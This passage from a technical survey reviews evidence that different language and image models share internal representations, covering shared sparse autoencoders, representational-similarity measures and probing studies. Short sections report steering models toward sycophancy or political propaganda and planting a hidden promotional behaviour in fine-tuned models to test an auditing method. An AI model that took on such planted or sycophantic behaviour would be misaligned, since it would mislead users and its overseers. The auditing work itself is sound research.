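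*Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter design for image models. At each training step, the encoder of one randomly chosen model computes the feature strengths, and every model's decoder uses them to rebuild that model's own activations. Each encoder therefore has to learn to compute strengths that work for all the models. Across three image models, the method found shared features for colours, textures and parts of objects, and some evidence that one model also had features of its own. *SPARC* (Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini, 2025) instead adds up each feature's strengths across all the models and keeps the features with the largest totals, so every model has the same active features. It also trains each model's strengths to rebuild the other models' activations.

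### How SharedSAE works

*SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) combined these ideas to train one dictionary on four small language models from different organisations: Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B, OLMo-2-1B and Gemma-3-1B. The dictionary has 32,768 features, of which 128 are active at a time. The training data were activations from about 85% of the way through each model, at 3.9 million positions in a collection of educational web pages.

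These models split text into tokens differently. One may treat "1989" as a single token while another splits it into "198" and "9". The alignment procedure extends one that Jiralerspong and Bricken wrote for two models. It goes through all four lists of tokens together, and when the current pieces of text differ, it lengthens the shortest piece until all four match. It then keeps each model's activation at the last token of its piece, so in this example it would pair the activation for "1989" with the one for "9". About 93% of the matched pieces are a single token in every model.

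Each encoder then computes a list a of non-negative strengths. To decide which features are active, SharedSAE scales each model's list to length 1, adds the lists, and takes the largest totals. Ognev and colleagues call this a vote:

active features = the 128 largest entries of Σₘ aₘ / ‖aₘ‖

To see why the scaling matters, suppose there are two features and only one may be active. Their strengths are 0.4 and 0.3 in both Qwen3 and Llama, and 300 and 400 in Gemma, whose activations are much larger. Without scaling, the second feature has the larger total, solely because of Gemma. After scaling, the strengths are 0.8 and 0.6 in Qwen3 and Llama, and 0.6 and 0.8 in Gemma. The totals are then 2.2 and 2.0, so the first feature is active instead. The real models' activations differ in typical size by a factor of about a thousand. When the researchers left out the scaling, Gemma accounted for 93%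 of the combined vote.

In half of the training steps, the active features for all four models are selected using the activations of one model, chosen at random. This form of model dropout makes it possible to use the dictionary later on one model alone. When only Gemma's activations were used to select the features, explained variance for Gemma was 0.155 in a smaller trial run without dropout, compared with 0.727 with it.

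SharedSAE's loss adds two kinds of error. The first comes from rebuilding each model's activation from that model's own feature strengths. The second, the cross-reconstruction loss, comes from passing each model's feature strengths through the other models' decoders, after correcting for the difference in size. This second loss ties feature 500 in Qwen3 to feature 500 in Llama.

### What a common list costs

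Ognev and colleagues compared SharedSAE with separate SAEs and with versions of the earlier designs that they trained themselves. The first five columns of numbers give explained variance. The last gives the average loss recovered, on a scale where replacing every activation with the average activation scores zero. For SharedSAE and SPARC, only the activations of the model being tested determine which features are selected.

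| Dictionary | Qwen3 | Llama-3.2 | OLMo-2 | Gemma-3 | Mean | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate SAE for each model | 0.838 | 0.807 | 0.812 | 0.868 | 0.831 | 0.963 |
| SharedSAE | 0.804 | 0.794 | 0.795 | 0.821 | 0.803 | 0.957 |
| Universal SAE | 0.760 | 0.743 | 0.750 | 0.787 | 0.760 | 0.925 |
| SPARC | 0.747 | 0.728 | 0.727 | 0.251 | 0.613 | 0.770 |
| Crosscoder | 0.679 | 0.690 | 0.693 | 0.233 | 0.574 | 0.882 |

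SharedSAE retains 96.6% of the separate SAEs' mean explained variance. The gap is somewhat larger when measured by how far the models' next-token predictions move from the originals, with an average divergence of 0.330 for SharedSAE and 0.274 for separate SAEs.

The 96.6% alone is little evidence of shared concepts. SharedSAE has as many trained parameters as four separate SAEs, and analysing Llama alone uses only Llama's encoder and decoder. Four unrelated SAEs with their features numbered at random would retain 100% on this test. The figure is informative about shared concepts only if features with the same number, such as feature 500, also mean much the same thing in every model.

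### Which agreement follows from the design

When all the models jointly select the active features, a feature that is inactive in one model is inactive in all of them. This raises the correlation between the feature's strengths in different models. Under joint selection, the median correlation was 0.94 for SPARC's features and 0.90 for SharedSAE's. When each model selected features on its own, SharedSAE's median fell to 0.785 and SPARC's fell to zero, although about a quarter of SPARC's features still agreed well across models.

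For comparison, Ognev and colleagues trained a separate SAE on each of the four models and paired each feature with its best match in another model. The median correlation was 0.428, so SharedSAE's is 1.8 times as high. For two SAEs trained on Qwen3 with different seeds, it was 0.770. Shared features therefore correlate across four different models about as well as the best matches between two SAEs trained on the same model. This suggests that much of the disagreement between separately trained SAEs comes from the SAEs rather than the models.

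The four models also agree on individual tokens well above chance. When each model independently selects its 128 features for a token, all four have about 59 features in common on average. When the selections are shuffled in a way that preserves how often each model uses each feature, the average is about 3. The paper also measures how evenly the four models use each feature, but this is less useful because shuffled features score 3.65 out of a possible 4, close to SharedSAE's 3.88.

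The cross-reconstruction results need similar care because SharedSAE used all four models, including the one whose activations were being predicted, to select the active features. It also used that model's activations to correct for size. On average over the twelve ordered pairs of models, one model's feature strengths explained 0.749 of the variance in the other's activations. An ordinary linear map between two models' activations did worse on every pair than an earlier version of SharedSAE, with a mean of 0.610 compared with 0.726.

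A stricter test used only one model's activations to select the features and a fixed number to correct for size. The second model then had to continue from the translated activation. This recovered 0.94 of the loss on average, compared with 0.95 to 0.97 for the second model's own features. However, the divergence from the original predictions roughly doubled, so the translation is less faithful than these figures suggest.

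Even these results come from training that rewards agreement. But the language models stay fixed, and each encoder computes a feature from the activations using only a linear formula with a cutoff. Training therefore can't add information to the activations and only selects which directions the encoders use. Agreement on held-out text shows that the four models contain much of the same information in a linearly readable form, which is evidence for the convergence claim.

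This result is much weaker evidence that the models share a discrete set of concepts. Joint training would make every model use the same set of axes even where the data favour no particular set. The correlations would then be high even though the axes came from SharedSAE rather than the models.

One of the paper's own experiments makes this a serious possibility. In the smaller trial, removing the cross-reconstruction loss hardly changed how well the dictionary reconstructed each model's activations from that model's own feature strengths. It did 94.3% as well as separate SAEs without the loss and 94.5% as well with it. But the median correlation fell from 0.874 to 0.698, and the variance explained by another model's strengths fell from 0.602 to 0.042. Part of the second drop may come from features having different scales in different models, which the cross-reconstruction loss would otherwise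 correct. A dictionary can therefore reconstruct each model's activations about equally well even when its feature strengths match much less closely across models.

Another worry is that the models agree only because they read the same passages, which could easily happen with features for single words. This can't be the whole explanation, since fewer than 2% of SharedSAE's features detect a single token, but some of the others are not much more abstract, with descriptions such as "word 'in' or 'of'" and "word-initial uppercase fragment". The researchers also searched for features for 13 kinds of concept reported in earlier work, and rejected most of the candidates. Those they accepted include one for positive judgements in both English and French, and one for hedges such as "perhaps" and "may".

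Ognev and colleagues repeated their measurements on Wikipedia, which SharedSAE was not trained on, and found a median correlation of 0.72. They conclude that the sharing is a property of the models and not of the text, a stronger conclusion than the test supports. Wikipedia is also mostly factual English prose, and all four models were probably trained on it. Their controls don't include language models with random weights.

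They are more careful about whether models converge in general, and say their experiments establish only that "a shared dictionary can be learned for the evaluated model roster". This seems to be the right reading of the main results.

### Do shared features have the same description?

Feature descriptions provide a more independent check because SharedSAE's training never uses them. Ognev and colleagues generated a description for each of 100 sampled features and scored how well it fitted in each model. Only 10.6% of descriptions reached the clarity threshold of 0.9 in a given model, though separate SAEs did no better. Descriptions that reached the threshold in at least one model had an average clarity of 0.85 across the four. Including the model in which each description qualified slightly inflates that average.

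In another test, the researchers described 90 features separately from each model's own examples, then compared the descriptions. For 88 of the features, the descriptions from all four models gave the same concept. However, most of the 90 came from a group chosen partly for high correlation across models, so this result does not estimate the rate of agreement for the whole dictionary.

A feature that fits the same description in several models may not have the same effect in each. The researchers added a feature's direction to each model's activations and recorded which 30 tokens became more likely. The median overlap between two models was 0.19, compared with zero for mismatched features. The overlap underestimates the similarity, since a feature for rock layers promoted words like "sedimentary" in Gemma and their Chinese equivalents in Qwen3. But there are also real differences, as scores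 for how well a description predicted the effect of changing a feature correlated only weakly across models. Features for month names were active on months in every model, yet strengthening them did not reliably make any of the models write about months.

### Adding a model to a finished dictionary

Leaving a model out of joint training is a harder test, because the features aren't fitted to it. Ognev and colleagues trained a dictionary on three of the models, froze it, then trained an encoder and decoder for the fourth, using the features that the first three had selected. The new encoder and decoder are together as large as an ordinary SAE. Only the other models' encoders and decoders stay fixed, which also fixes the meaning of each numbered feature.

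When the added models selected features on their own, they reached an average of 97.9% of their separate SAEs' explained variance, and the median correlation with the original models' features was 0.785, the same as for joint training. Hunyuan-1.8B, from an unrelated developer, and a version of Llama-3.2-1B trained to follow instructions were also added to the four-model dictionary, with no loss relative to their own SAEs. If this continues to work, one set of feature descriptions could serve for later models, which would then take less work to oversee.

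Qwen3.5-2B was a harder test because three quarters of its blocks use a different form of attention. It reached 97% of its own SAE's performance when its encoder had been trained to select features by itself, but only 43% without that training. The information was therefore present in the model, but reading it out depended on how the encoder was trained.

The paper's most convincing result may come from a method included only as a weaker baseline. The researchers fitted an ordinary linear map from the held-out Gemma's activations to Qwen3's and then used Qwen3's existing encoder, instead of training a sparse encoder for Gemma. The fit did not reward agreement between features, and the features had been learned without Gemma. Even so, the median correlation with the features of Llama and OLMo was 0.722. The method explained only 69% as much variance as a separate SAE, so the map preserved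 the shared features better than it preserved the activation as a whole.

Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, attach new models in a simpler way. Their atlas is a dictionary of 65,536 features trained on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. A new model gets only a linear decoder, and the feature strengths come from the original four models reading the same text. Two atlases, each with a different model left out, make it possible to compare a model's results as a member and as an outsider:

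| Model | Explained variance as a member | Explained variance when left out |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.47 | 0.27 |

Wu and Che interpret the shortfall as a measure of what the four original models fail to cover, but some of it probably comes from the method. When Ognev and colleagues attached the held-out Gemma to SharedSAE with only a decoder, it reached 79.5% of the performance of its separate SAE. When they also gave it its own encoder, it reached 98.4%. Gemma seems to have had most of the same features as the other models, but at different strengths.

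### Features found in one model only

Ognev and colleagues also looked for features that only one model used. Many of the initial candidates turned out to be shared once the researchers examined more text or removed the limit of 128 active features. This left 24 features, or 0.07% of the dictionary, that were active in one model and almost never in the others. Twenty-one of these belonged to Gemma. The low count is weak evidence of convergence, because a loss that rewards sharing would discourage such features however different the models were.

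Jiralerspong and Bricken built a preference for features unique to one model into their crosscoder. They reserved 5% of its 131,072 features for each of two models and fixed the decoder directions of those features at zero in the other model. On artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, this version recovered more of the concepts unique to one model than a standard crosscoder did, but usually with more false positives. Both versions learned these concepts later in training than the shared ones, which is direct evidence of a bias towards sharing. The method can't be used to measure what proportion of features are unique to one model, because the researchers set that proportion in advance.

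The first comparison was between Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, and the second was between OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and a DeepSeek model based on Qwen3-8B. The highlighted features concern politics and company policy. Qwen3 had a feature for agreement with the positions of the Chinese Communist Party, as well as narrower ones for Taiwan and Hong Kong. Llama had one for American exceptionalism. In the second comparison, the DeepSeek model also had a feature for the Party's positions, while GPT-OSS had one for refusing requests over copyright and another for identifying itself as ChatGPT.

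Jiralerspong and Bricken tested what these features do by strengthening or weakening them and observing the models' answers. Qwen3 normally refused to answer when asked about Tiananmen Square. Strengthening the Party feature made it produce propaganda, while weakening the feature made it answer more truthfully. Strengthening the copyright feature made GPT-OSS refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

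They then tested whether each feature was exclusive to one model. Using data separate from the crosscoder's, they trained a linear map between the two models' activations, used it to translate the feature's direction into the other model, and strengthened it there. A language model rated the similarity of the effects in the two models from 1 to 5, and the exclusivity score was 6 minus that rating. The main political and policy features all received the maximum score of 5. This is good evidence that their directions do not carry over to the other model in a simple way, although a linear map might also translate a rarely used direction badly.

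Some features were more reproducible than others. Of the five crosscoders that Jiralerspong and Bricken trained with reserved features, the Party feature appeared in all five, the American exceptionalism feature in four, and the narrower Chinese political features in two or three. They say that most reserved features don't correspond to meaningful differences in behaviour. They found the examples above partly by asking a language model to flag features related to censorship, bias and other potential harms, so the examples don't show that models differ mainly in their politics.

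Wu and Che found a similar difference by training a second dictionary on what their atlas failed to reconstruct. As a check, they trained Mistral and Qwen2.5 to promote things the original models did not, such as an invented dessert brand. The second dictionary's top-ranked feature matched the planted behaviour in all six runs. In the ordinary Qwen2.5, the second dictionary yielded a group of features for emergency powers, the suspension of media during unrest, and law-and-order arguments. Weakening these features reduced the share of law-and-order answers on a set of social questions from 100% to 42%. Wu and Che had searched specifically for political features, and the four models in this atlas all came from Western developers. They note that these features might no longer stand out if the atlas included models with training more like Qwen's.

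Jiralerspong and Bricken say explicitly that their result concerns a direction in activation space, not what a model can understand, so it doesn't show that Llama lacks the concept of Chinese Communist Party alignment. The same crosscoder also supports the case for shared structure. They took a direction that made Llama sycophantic, found the ten shared features closest to it, and combined the corresponding directions in Qwen3. Adding the combined direction made Qwen3 sycophantic in a very similar way.

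The features the two studies highlight mostly concern how a model responds to a topic, which developers can change with further training, so they are only weak evidence against convergence. It would be much stronger evidence if one capable model had a feature for some ordinary part of the world that another capable model could not recognise, but neither study looked for such a feature.

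## Comparing whole activation spaces as models grow

The comparisons in the last four sections all depend on dictionaries, which are often unreliable. Researchers can avoid dictionaries by comparing activation spaces directly. They run the same inputs through two models and check whether inputs that are close together in one model's space are also close together in the other's. For example, the two spaces agree if, in both, a passage about cheddar is near one about brie and far from one about tax law.

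This kind of test doesn't use an SAE, so an SAE's seed can't affect the result. It also works when two models use different coordinates, because rotating a model's activations leaves every distance unchanged. For the same reason, it can't show which concepts the models represent. For example, two models that used the two sets of axes from the three-dimensional example in the section on seeds would match perfectly on this test.

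### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) argues that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they learn from different kinds of data. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. Images and text correspond to the shadows, and the shared model describes the world that produces both. This is close to the convergence claim of the natural abstraction hypothesis, but it adds the prediction that more capable models have more similar representations. Huh and colleagues reason that fewer representations work when a model must perform many tasks, and that a larger model is more likely to be able to reach the best one.

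They measure agreement by mutual nearest neighbours. For each input i, they find its k nearest neighbours in model A, N_A(i), and in model B, N_B(i). The score is the average share of neighbours that the two lists have in common, over n inputs:

s = (1/n) Σᵢ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

If the neighbours in models A and B are random and unrelated, each of A's k neighbours has a probability of k/(n − 1) of also being among B's. For 10 neighbours among 1,000 inputs, the chance level is 10/999, or about 1%.

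Huh and colleagues first compared 78 image models and found that those that did well on a range of visual tasks agreed more with one another than weak models did. They then compared image models with language models by giving the image models pictures from Wikipedia and the language models the captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its nearest neighbours agreed with those of the image models.

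The agreement is well above chance but low. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 0.135 for the language model OpenLLaMA-3B and the image model DINOv2 on 1,024 of these pairs. On average, the two models share between one and two of their ten nearest neighbours.

Two language models given the same passage could form similar representations because of the words alone. Comparing representations of images with representations of their captions avoids this problem. A picture and its caption share no surface features, so any similarity must come from what both are about.

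### Why CKA has a high chance level

The other common measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), uses all the similarities between inputs instead of only the nearest neighbours. It starts by subtracting a model's average activation from every activation. Then, for every two inputs i and j, it takes the inner product of their activations, which gives a table K with n rows and n columns. CKA is the cosine similarity between the two models' tables, with each table treated as one long list:

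CKA = Σᵢⱼ Kᴬᵢⱼ Kᴮᵢⱼ / (‖Kᴬ‖ ‖Kᴮ‖)

The score is 1 when the two models' similarity tables are proportional, but it isn't zero when the models are unrelated. The diagonal of each table contains every input's similarity to itself, which is always positive. In a space with many dimensions, unrelated vectors are nearly perpendicular, so the other entries are close to zero and the diagonal makes up much of the table. Because both diagonals are positive, they raise the score even for unrelated models.

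Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the exact average for randomly paired inputs:

chance CKA = √(r_A r_B) / (n − 1)

Here r is the effective dimension of a model's activations on these inputs. It equals 1 if they vary along a single line, and d if they vary equally along d directions. For random vectors with d numbers each, the formula gives approximately d/(n + d). With 1,000 inputs, two unrelated sets of random vectors would have a CKA of about 0.09 if d is 100, 0.5 if d is 1,000, and 0.8 if d is 4,000. The chance level for ten nearest neighbours is 1% in all three cases. Real activations vary mostly along fewer directions, so their chance CKA is lower, but a wider model can still have a higher CKA just because it is wider.

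### Correcting for width and depth

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, asked how much of the reported convergence comes from effects like this. They also identified a second problem. Researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. A 12-layer image model forms 384 layer pairs with a 32-layer language model and 960 with an 80-layer one. The best of 960 chance scores tends to be higher than the best of 384. Larger models are usually wider and deeper, so they could seem to converge even if they had nothing in common.

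Their remedy is null calibration. They shuffle the captions so that each picture has a random one, then repeat the whole calculation, including the search for the best pair of layers. After many shuffles, they take the score τ that only 5% of the shuffled results exceed, and rescale the real score s:

calibrated score = (s − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if s is below τ

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of image and language models. It reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for mutual nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models are converging on which inputs are neighbours, but not on an overall geometry. Using a version of CKA that is sensitive mainly to small distances, they also found no agreement on the distances between nearby inputs.

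They call this narrower claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. It is weaker than the Platonic one, since models that agree on every distance must also agree on every neighbour.

### Searching among millions of images

An input's nearest neighbours depend on what else is in the collection. Among 1,024 pictures from all over Wikipedia, the nearest neighbours of a car may simply be the few other vehicles. Koepke and colleagues therefore searched for neighbours of the same pictures and captions in much larger collections. With 15 million image–caption pairs to search, the share of neighbours that matched between DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA fell from 13.5% to 0.8%, which is still thousands of times the chance level.

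Scores fell much less when both models took the same kind of input. For example, two sizes of OpenLLaMA, or two different image models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the large collections. The score for images and text also remained stable as the collection grew if the number of neighbours was always 1% of the total. Koepke and colleagues conclude that image and language models agree on broad categories but arrange the details differently.

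They illustrate this with a car. In a large collection, its nearest neighbour in the image model is another car in the same pose, while in the language model it is a caption about the same make of car. This kind of disagreement is only weak evidence against shared concepts. Suppose both models represent make and pose, but pose affects distances more in the image model and make affects them more in the language model. If the options were the same make in a new pose and a new make in the same pose, the nearest neighbour would differ between the models even though they had exactly the same concepts.

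Short captions could also explain the disagreement, since most don't mention the pose. Koepke and colleagues tested this on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, using generated captions of up to 500 words. Agreement rose with caption length but levelled off at 100 to 250 words. By then, CKA had reached 83 to 92% of its level for two image models, while RSA had reached only 51 to 58%. RSA, which Lan and colleagues used on decoder directions, here compares the ranking of all distances between inputs. CKA is higher because a few broad directions dominate it. When the researchers kept only the three strongest directions in each model, the RSA score was 0.75, and adding the rest lowered it to 0.55.

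The evidence favours convergence much more when only language models are compared. Six language models from different families ranked the distances between captions within an ImageNet class almost identically, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. However, they all processed the same captions and were probably trained on much of the same text.

Koepke and colleagues also checked whether the trend towards more agreement with image models continues in newer language models. They tested 55 language models on the original collection of 1,024 pairs. When they measured capability by tests of reasoning and knowledge, such as school science questions and mathematics problems, agreement with DINOv2 stopped rising among the recent models. The rise partly continued when they used measures closer to predicting text. They kept the image model fixed, so agreement might still rise if image models improved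 alongside the language models.

### Neighbours, trees and distances

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that Gröger and colleagues' contrast between local and global agreement mixes up two properties of the measures. Mutual nearest neighbours is local and ignores the size of distances, while CKA is global and depends on it. A fair comparison would change one of these properties at a time.

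You and colleagues therefore needed a global measure that ignores the size of distances. They used the minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the smallest total length that connects all the inputs. For each of the same 204 pairs of models, they counted the links that the two models' trees shared. After calibration, the overlap was significant for every pair and generally rose with model size. They conclude that models also converge globally when only the links are compared.

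They then gave each shared link or neighbour a weight that falls as the two models disagree about its length:

weight = exp(−|log(D_A / D_B)| / t)

D_A and D_B are the two distances, rescaled to be comparable, and t sets the tolerance. Agreement was about 85% of its original level at t = 1, but only 5 to 6% at t = 0.01. This drop is not very informative, because at the lower tolerance even a 1% difference between the distances reduces the weight to 0.37, and a 5% difference reduces it to less than 0.01. You et al. place more emphasis on the finding that agreement rises less steeply with model size as the test becomes stricter.

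In October 2026, Shi and colleagues argued that these studies disagree largely because some apply stricter criteria than others. Taken literally, the Platonic hypothesis implies that models agree on all distances. Its main evidence concerns only neighbours, and two models can agree on those while disagreeing on other distances.

Shi and colleagues' strongest criticism of You and colleagues is that the tree test is less global than it appears. A minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the links shared by the image and language models were of this kind, so the tree test mostly repeats the neighbour test with k = 1. The remaining links matched more often than chance, but no trend with model size has been established.

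They also argue that enlarging the collection changes what the score measures, because the ten nearest neighbours are closer to the input in a larger collection. Some decline is therefore expected, but its size depends on the models. When they enlarged the collection from 256 to 16,384 photographs, the median score for image and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085, but it barely changed for copies of the language model Pythia-410M trained with different seeds.

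Gröger and colleagues' result looks less secure after this analysis. The shuffled threshold for CKA tends to follow whichever pair of layers has the highest chance level, which need not be the pair with the best real match. Suppose a small model has a raw score of 0.5 and a threshold of 0.2, and a larger one has a score of 0.6 and a threshold of 0.4. Calibration gives the small model 0.3/0.8, or 0.38, and the larger one 0.2/0.6, or 0.33, so their order reverses. Shi and colleagues found this pattern in some real model families but not others. The table gives the average rank correlation between a language model's size and its CKA with image models:

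| Language model family | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When they used the middle or last layer instead of searching for the best pair, calibration did not change the direction of the trend in any of the four families. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question, which seems right. Their results don't prove convergence either, since two of the families have only three sizes each. A small change in how activations are prepared can also reverse the trends. Huh and colleagues cut off extreme activation values before comparing models. Without that step, the trend for BLOOMZ at the middle layer went from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for nearest neighbours. The neighbour trend had remained after every other correction, but this reversal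 is a reason to be careful with it too.

Shi and colleagues also found that real image and language models differ in which inputs they place closer together. Allowing for a stretch that keeps the distances in the same order explained almost none of the disagreement left by a simple linear rescaling. A disagreement due only to such a stretch would be fairly harmless, and they prove that this can happen when two simple learners have different training objectives.

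*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that researchers have not agreed on what models are supposed to converge on. Until they do, the meaning of "convergence" depends largely on which measure they choose.

### Agreement without the same reasoning

Models that agree strongly on distances might still use their representations differently. Usama and Chang (2026) tested this in *Convergence Without Understanding* by comparing 14 language models from eight families on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and common misconceptions. They repeated part of the analysis with two larger models.

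Usama and Chang found that models' representations were more similar on hard problems than on easy ones. The average CKA was 0.897 on problems that at most four of the models solved, and 0.830 on problems that at least ten solved. This is the opposite of what we would expect if the similarity came from representing the world correctly. Mathematics was an exception, with a CKA of 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. They suggest this is because arithmetic allows few correct methods, but they came up with this explanation after seeing the result.

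These are raw CKA scores from groups of about 200 problems, and most of the models' activations have thousands of dimensions, so the chance level could be high. The neighbour test, which uses five neighbours, has a chance level of only about 2.5%, and it also gave hard problems a higher score (0.645) than easy ones (0.584). The mix of subjects may explain part of the gap. Within single subjects, the difference in CKA between hard and easy problems ranged from +0.110 for science to −0.122 for mathematics, with an average of only 0.02.

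Usama and Chang next divided each model at the first layer where a probe could predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly. CKA between models averaged 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. They infer that the models encode problems in similar ways and then reason differently. But they did not compare the reasoning steps, and late layers also prepare each model's output in its own token vocabulary. The paper also reports a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274.

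The convergence claim is that learners use the same summaries, not just contain them, so Usama and Chang's third experiment is the most relevant. They trained a probe to predict from one model's activations whether that model would answer correctly, then applied it to another model, where it was right 66% of the time. Always guessing the more common outcome would have been right 62.9% of the time. Removing the directions the probe relied on changed only 1.5% of answers, or 5.5% in a larger sample, so the shared information seems to have little effect on the answers. But a direction that predicts success might just mark a problem as easy, and a model wouldn't need that information to solve it. Removing directions that represent the content of the problem would be a better test.

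Usama and Chang's most important control used models with random weights. The average CKA between these untrained models was 0.864, compared with 0.612 between trained ones. Usama and Chang conclude that training makes models' representations diverge. Another possibility is that untrained models are similar because they all reflect simple properties of the text, such as which words it contains, and that training replaces this with a partial similarity based on something more useful. CKA can't distinguish these explanations. Null calibration wouldn't help, because untrained models given the same passages would also score above a shuffled baseline. High similarity between two language models is therefore weak evidence of shared learning without a random-weight comparison.

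### Which claims this evidence can reach

This evidence bears mainly on convergence, one of the three claims in the natural abstraction hypothesis. Image and language models agree on broad categories well above chance despite their very different inputs, which is fairly good evidence for a modest version of that claim. It provides little evidence about whether the models share a discrete set of concepts, because the distances between their representations can all match even when their axes differ.

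A picture and its caption are also a rough example of the two parts in Wentworth and Lorell's definition of a natural latent, which requires that the latent be readable from either part alone. An object's general category usually passes this test, but its pose fails if the caption doesn't mention it. So the theory would predict disagreement about details missing from the captions. The disagreement that remains with long, detailed captions is harder to explain this way, although much of it could come from models weighting the same concepts differently.

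Agreement between models also doesn't show what their activations represent. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, apply an argument from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose an internal state is active for dogs, and also for horses in poor light. It could represent dogs and sometimes be mistaken, or it could represent "dog or badly lit horse". If two models have the same state and make the same mistakes, comparing them can't show which of these it represents. Landau and Keren suggest looking at how the rest of the model uses the state.

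This limits how well the comparisons can test the human-compatibility claim. Two models could arrange inputs identically but in a way no person would recognise, and neither measure would show this.

The evidence on abstractability is weaker still, since two models can agree whether or not the world has small summaries. The ImageNet result is suggestive, because image and language models agreed most when the researchers kept only three directions. But each kind of model also arranged inputs consistently along the remaining directions, so a summary that kept only the shared part would lose information the models have learned.

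## Probing for the state of the world in different models

A probe tests whether a model's activations encode a known quantity that the experimenter chose in advance, such as a city's latitude. Finding the same quantity in several models supports the convergence claim. It also identifies something the models have in common, which a close match between their activation spaces may not reveal. Because a person chose the quantity, the result also bears on human-compatibility. The number of dimensions a model uses for the quantity gives a rough idea of how small the summary is.

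### The Othello board

Board games are convenient for probing because the experimenter always knows the true state of the board. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board. A legal move traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves that gave only the square each player chose, not the state of the board. But some discs change colour several times in a game, so keeping track of them makes it much easier to predict legal moves.

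Li and colleagues trained a separate probe for each square to classify it as black, white or empty. Their nonlinear probes, which were small neural networks, had an error rate of 1.7%, compared with 26.2% for the same kind of probe on a model with random weights (recounted in Yuan and Søgaard, 2025, *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*). Linear probes had error rates of 21 to 24%, hardly better than the nonlinear probes on the random-weight model.

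Neel Nanda and colleagues changed the labels in 2023. They asked whether each disc belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), and linear probes then worked well. The likely reason is that the rules are the same for both players. A model that labels discs as mine and yours can use one set of calculations on every turn, while a model that labels them black and white would need two. Let m be 1 for my disc and −1 for yours, and let t be 1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. The disc's colour, with 1 for black and −1 for white, is then

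c = m · t

A linear probe can add multiples of m and t, but it can't multiply m by t. If both values of t are equally common, m agrees with c half the time. A nonlinear probe can learn the product, so the probes in the first study were probably doing part of the calculation themselves. Both teams also edited the board encoded in the activations and found that the model's predicted moves changed accordingly, so the encoding affects the output.

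A probe can also score well because its target is easy to guess from the input. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, therefore compares each score with a floor, which is the best score that a simple classifier reaches without using the model. The floor and the highest possible score, the ceiling, give a scale:

share of headroom = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

For Othello, the simple classifier receives information about which player placed each disc and how long ago. It does not compute which discs changed colour, but it is still right about 80% of the time. The maximum possible accuracy is 100%, because the moves fully determine the board.

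| Labels | Probe | Probe accuracy | Floor | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black, white, empty | Linear | 0.74 | 0.80 | Below the floor |
| Black, white, empty | Nonlinear | 0.89 | 0.80 | 45% |
| Mine, yours, empty | Linear | 0.99 | 0.81 | 92% |

The linear probe for black and white does worse than a classifier that ignores every colour change. With the other labels, the linear probe correctly classifies almost everything the simple classifier misses. This is good evidence that the model computes the colour changes, although a classifier that predicted some of them would set a higher baseline. Garg used fewer training positions than the original studies, so these probe scores are probably slightly too low.

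### The same game in seven models

Yuan and Søgaard trained seven language models on Othello, including GPT-2, T5, Mistral and Qwen2.5. After training on the full set of artificial games, all seven made illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time. To compare the models internally, they used 1,000 games to fit a linear map from one model's final-layer activations to another's, then measured the cosine similarity between the mapped activations and the second model's actual activations. The average similarity ranged from 0.69 to 0.93 across seven pairs of models. A second method, which used no information about which activations corresponded, gave 0.73 to 0.97.

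Yuan and Søgaard's view that this is stronger evidence for a shared board than the earlier probes seems doubtful. A model prepares its next move in the final layer, and all seven models choose from the same 60 squares. Two models that predict similar moves could therefore have similar final activations even if their earlier layers differed. The comparison also has no baseline from untrained models. The models it used were trained on only 20,000 games and still made illegal moves 24 to 38% of the time on the artificial games. A more direct test would train a probe for "mine" and "yours" on one model, then use the linear map to apply it to another.

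### Maps and dates

Othello-GPT was trained only on Othello games. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) tested Llama-2 and Pythia models, which were trained on ordinary text. They collected the names of about 40,000 places around the world and 37,500 historical figures, along with American places, works of entertainment and news headlines. They ran each name or headline through the models and trained linear probes on the activation at its last token. The probes predicted latitude and longitude for places, the year of death for people, and the date of release or publication for the rest.

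The table gives R², the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for. The last column gives Garg's floors, the R² of predictions made using only short strings of letters from the name.

| Dataset | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-70B | Spelling alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| United States places | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.46 |
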